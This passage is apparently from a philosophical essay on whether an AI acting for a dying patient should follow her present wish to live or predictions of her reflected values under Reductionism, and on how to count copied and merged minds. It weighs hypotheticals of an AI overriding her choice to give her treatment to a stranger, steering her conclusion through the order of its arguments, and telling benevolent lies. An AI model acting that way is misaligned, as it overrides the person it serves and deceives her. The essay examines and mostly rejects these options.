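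*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values are easier to predict than people suppose, because many of them serve other values. If an AI knows that the patient longs to see her granddaughter graduate in June, it can infer that she wants to be alive in June. This kind of inference works well for the part of her self-concern that serves her projects, but less well for her dread of dying in pain, which may not serve any other value. That dread is the part of her self-concern that the Extreme Claim puts in doubt.

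### Applying the predicted revision now

An AI could predict how reflection would change the patient's values and immediately act on the new values. An argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) supports this. If you would refuse a drink after learning more about it, perhaps because it contains poison, you have a reason not to drink it now. Similarly, if you know that further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you already have a reason to pursue it.

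The argument is persuasive about poison because almost everybody who learned of the poison would put the glass down, but people who learn that Reductionism is true react less uniformly. The essay is also mainly about who should make civilization's largest decisions. It suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while wise AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe, which is quite different from an AI overriding a patient's decision about her own treatment.

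It is also odd to justify letting someone die by appealing to a later self's approval. When Fred opens box B, finds the diamond and is glad, he confirms the AI's prediction. But if the AI gives away the patient's treatment, she will die before she can become the reflective woman who would have approved, so nobody will ever be able to check the prediction.

A prediction that nobody can check also makes manipulation easy to hide. Yudkowsky thinks we should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. A hospital that wanted to save money could make the same claim about its patients. Even a well-meaning AI might go wrong if it idealized people too much. One of Sobel's objections to ideal advisers is that a perfected adviser might compare the patient's ordinary life with its own and conclude that she would be better off dead. A reader of Arbital's page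 suggests limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills the patient could acquire. This would probably deal with Sobel's case, but an adviser with only human abilities could still accept the Extreme Claim.

The policy is hardest to defend for people who never ask what their survival consists in, and most people never will. A prediction of what such a person would think after fifty years of philosophy describes someone they were never going to become, and they may regard that someone as a stranger.

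### Preserving present self-concern

The opposite policy is to give the patient's years the weight she gives them now. This respects her stated wish and fits the default of rescuing a value when the thing valued turns out to have parts. It is also easy for her to predict, so she can make plans without worrying that her AI will change the weight because of a new argument.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason not to make her values consistent. People have many values that respond to different situations and often conflict, and the paper argues that this makes them more robust, because each value keeps the others from going to extremes. The patient's concern for herself stops her from giving away everything she has, and her concern for strangers stops her from disregarding their interests. If an AI resolved the conflict by removing one of these concerns, it would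 also remove a check on the other.

The argument against preserving people's present values is that they contain mistakes. Yudkowsky wants an AI to help us discover which of our ordinary practices will later look the way slavery does now. Bentham's Bulldog compares locking in our present values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If people's self-concern rests partly on a false belief in a further fact, an AI that preserved it forever would also preserve the error.

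This objection is strongest against an AI that keeps everybody's self-concern as it is today, whatever they come to think, and much weaker against one that follows the patient's present concern and changes course if she does. But if the AI follows her, she may die or make some other irreversible choice while she is still mistaken. She might refuse a life-saving operation because she believed her soul would not survive it, even though, by her own standards, a better understanding of what she is would have removed her reason for refusing.

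### Acting only where the revisions agree

An AI could work out several reasonable ways in which the patient's values might develop, and act only where they all lead to the same choice. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by coherence, applied to the possible futures of one person. It would settle many cases. For example, if the treatment would otherwise go to waste, the AI would give it to her under any of the three weights in the table, since even the lowest, 0.5, is above zero.

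When the stranger needs the treatment too, the revisions disagree and the AI needs a fallback. Arbital's advice to leave the pizza alone works because people can go on choosing their own toppings, but leaving the treatment in the cupboard is the worst outcome by all three weights. Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open doesn't settle the matter either, because neither the patient nor the stranger can reconsider after dying. The patient's own wish seems to be the only sensible fallback, which makes this policy very similar to preservation whenever the question is difficult.

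The result also depends on which revisions the AI considers reasonable. If it leaves out the Extreme Claim, the others agree and the patient lives. If it includes every view that some intelligent person has defended, a single unusual view can block almost any decision. Requiring only 95 per cent agreement would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to choose the figure and decide how to count the philosophers.

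### Weighing the revisions

An AI that is unsure which claim is right could take both into account. If it thinks the Extreme and Moderate Claims are equally likely, it can average their weights of 0.1 and 0.65 to get 0.375. Her five years then count for 1.875 and the stranger's ten for 1, so she gets the treatment. The AI would have to be about 82 per cent confident in the Extreme Claim before it gave the treatment to the stranger.

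This seems to solve the problem, but it depends on a choice of scale. The first table represents the Extreme Claim by lowering the weight on the patient's years to 0.1, the same as a stranger's. We could equally represent it by leaving her years at 1 and raising the stranger's to 1. On the Extreme Claim alone, the choice makes no difference, since the stranger wins by two to one either way. But it changes the average:

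| How the Extreme Claim is represented | Her average | The stranger's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her years fall to 0.1 | (3.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.875 | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 | She gets the treatment |
| The stranger's years rise to 1 | (3.25 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.125 | (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 | The stranger gets it |

The AI is equally confident in the two claims in both rows. The patient's survival depends on whether losing special concern for oneself means caring less about oneself or more about everyone else. Parfit reported some of both, though Adams doubted that the two changes go together.

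Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. The patient's AI could set up a similar parliament of her possible later selves. Selves who accept the Moderate Claim would care a great deal about whether she died this week, while those who accept the Extreme Claim would care as much about every other dying patient as about her, and could do more to help patients elsewhere. They might agree that she should have the treatment and leave most of her money to a hospital for the poor. Forethought thinks this kind of trade is more likely to lead to a good future than universal agreement is.

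Even so, the patient did not ask for a bargain among the people she might have become. If she has clearly said that she wants to live and that her money should go to her children, such a bargain is a strange reason to do anything else. Weighing the views of her possible selves seems more useful when she has left a question open, or when she can't speak and nobody knows what she wanted.

### Offering the arguments and letting her decide

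The AI could instead tell the patient about Reductionism and the replies to it, and then do what she asks. If she changes her mind, the change is her own rather than the AI's prediction. She can also refuse to take part, which gives her earlier self a say. Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings, once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He adds that a powerful AI calls for different precautions, because a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it doesn't help anyone.

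*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if doing so takes a reasonable amount of time and effort. This gives the patient some reason to listen. But the proof assumes that the time and effort are negligible, and a woman with a week to live may not want to spend an afternoon reading about brain transplants. The result also concerns refining values, and it is uncertain whether losing one's fear of death refines a value or replaces it.

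AI developers' published guidance mostly favours this policy. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude, says that by good values it means genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed set of correct values. The legal and policy publication Lawfare describes the document as asking Claude for a kind of professional reticence, presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating one. OpenAI similarly says that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prioritises user and developer control within fixed limits. The Model Spec includes the principle "Seek the truth together" and compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity. By these standards, an AI could explain the Extreme Claim to a patient who asked about it, but should not try to talk her into it.

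Balance is hard to achieve because an AI that could predict the patient's reactions would know which order of arguments would calm her and which would frighten her. It could choose her conclusion for her without saying anything false or leaving anything out. It might do better to let her choose where to start, or to pick the order at random and tell her so. Lawfare also notes that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral between ethical traditions. Many traditions put the family or community above individual autonomy, and a patient from one of them may want her children to decide with her.

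Something other than the arguments may also persuade people. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants discussed everyday moral dilemmas with a language model. The model was no more persuasive when it gave good reasons for its recommendation than when it gave none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If the patient responds the same way, the AI could change her mind just by letting her see which answer it preferred. Her own death is much more serious than a dilemma in an experiment, so she may resist more than the participants did, but being ill and frightened could make her resist less.

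Yudkowsky had a different reason to keep an AI's conclusions from people. He thought an AI that had extrapolated our wishes would hurt humanity by arguing with us or showing us its reasoning, because we should work out our own philosophies. This worry is reasonable if the AI announces what the inquiry would ultimately conclude, but less convincing if it presents arguments people have already published, along with the replies to them.

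Silence can also become deceptive. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, points out that idealized humanity might approve of some benevolent lies, and that an AI following extrapolated wishes would then tell those lies. It might assure a dying man that he has an immortal soul. The paper proposes a minimum standard of honesty that no extrapolation can override. Under that standard, an AI need not bring up Reductionism with someone who has never asked about it. If he asks what the AI thinks he would want after long reflection, it should tell him and say how uncertain it is.

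Some people will never want the discussion. Forethought suspects that many would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is really good, or would see their idealized selves as alien creatures. Even a willing listener may not have time to follow an argument that a cleverer version of her would find convincing. Forethought compares the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. In these cases, the AI should act on the person's existing self-concern, because the only alternative is to apply a revision she has not made and may not be able to understand.

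For the patient who has said she wants to live, offering the arguments seems the best of the five policies, provided that she can decline to hear them and still get the treatment. Offering them years earlier, when she was well, would be better still, because a hospital bed is a bad place to learn that her survival might matter less than she thought.

### Counting copies and merged minds

Suppose a machine made an exact copy of the patient last week, and the copy now lives in another city. If Relation R is what matters, the patient's death would now destroy little besides a week of memories and whatever she would have done differently from her copy. Even an AI that accepted the Moderate Claim might then lower the weight on her five years below 0.2. But if her self-concern is for the consciousness of one particular brain, the copy does not reduce her loss, and the weight should not change.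 The AI therefore has to know what her self-concern is for before it can tell how much she stands to lose.

The extrapolation could itself create people. Yudkowsky considers whether an AI might have to model someone in so much detail that the model became conscious. If so, an AI that ran a thousand such models of the patient reflecting on whether she should mind dying would create a thousand conscious people who remembered being her, and would end them when it had its answer. Yudkowsky suggests using less detailed models, but worries that forbidding conscious ones could bias the predictions.

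An AI that acts for humanity also has to decide how many people there are. Arbital proposes extrapolating the values of everyone now alive, including young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because this boundary is simple and people could agree on it in advance. A reader replies that it is not the only natural choice, since a rich man might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. If people can be copied, any such boundary becomes harder to maintain.

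If every copy gets a full say, people have a reason to copy themselves. In a group of ten, a woman who made ninety copies of herself would control 91 votes out of 100. Cederborg's objection would also become more serious. If one person in a thousand wants to make everyone else's life hell, making nine copies of himself would raise his share of the population from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

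Dividing one vote among the copies removes this incentive. It seems fair on the first day, when they agree about everything. After forty years, they may have different friends, politics and memories, and a fraction of a vote each will seem unjust. Identical twins come from a single embryo, and nobody thinks they should share a vote. Yet if copies gain full votes as they grow apart, someone could still increase his influence by copying himself and waiting.

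Merging causes the reverse problem. If two people who merge their minds keep only one vote, they lose influence. If they keep both, someone could copy himself, wait until the copy had earned a full vote, then merge with it and have two. The only rule that nobody could exploit would fix everyone's share at the start, divide it whenever a person divides, and add shares together whenever people merge. Under that rule, a thousand quite different people descended from one ancestor would together have the same say as one neighbour who had never copied himself.

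If Reductionism is true, the AI cannot avoid these choices by discovering how many people there are. It could know everything about two half-merged minds and find that "Is this one person or two?" is an empty question. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whom to include next, including whether chimpanzees should have a say. But the AI has to count people before it can find a majority, and different ways of counting might produce different majorities.
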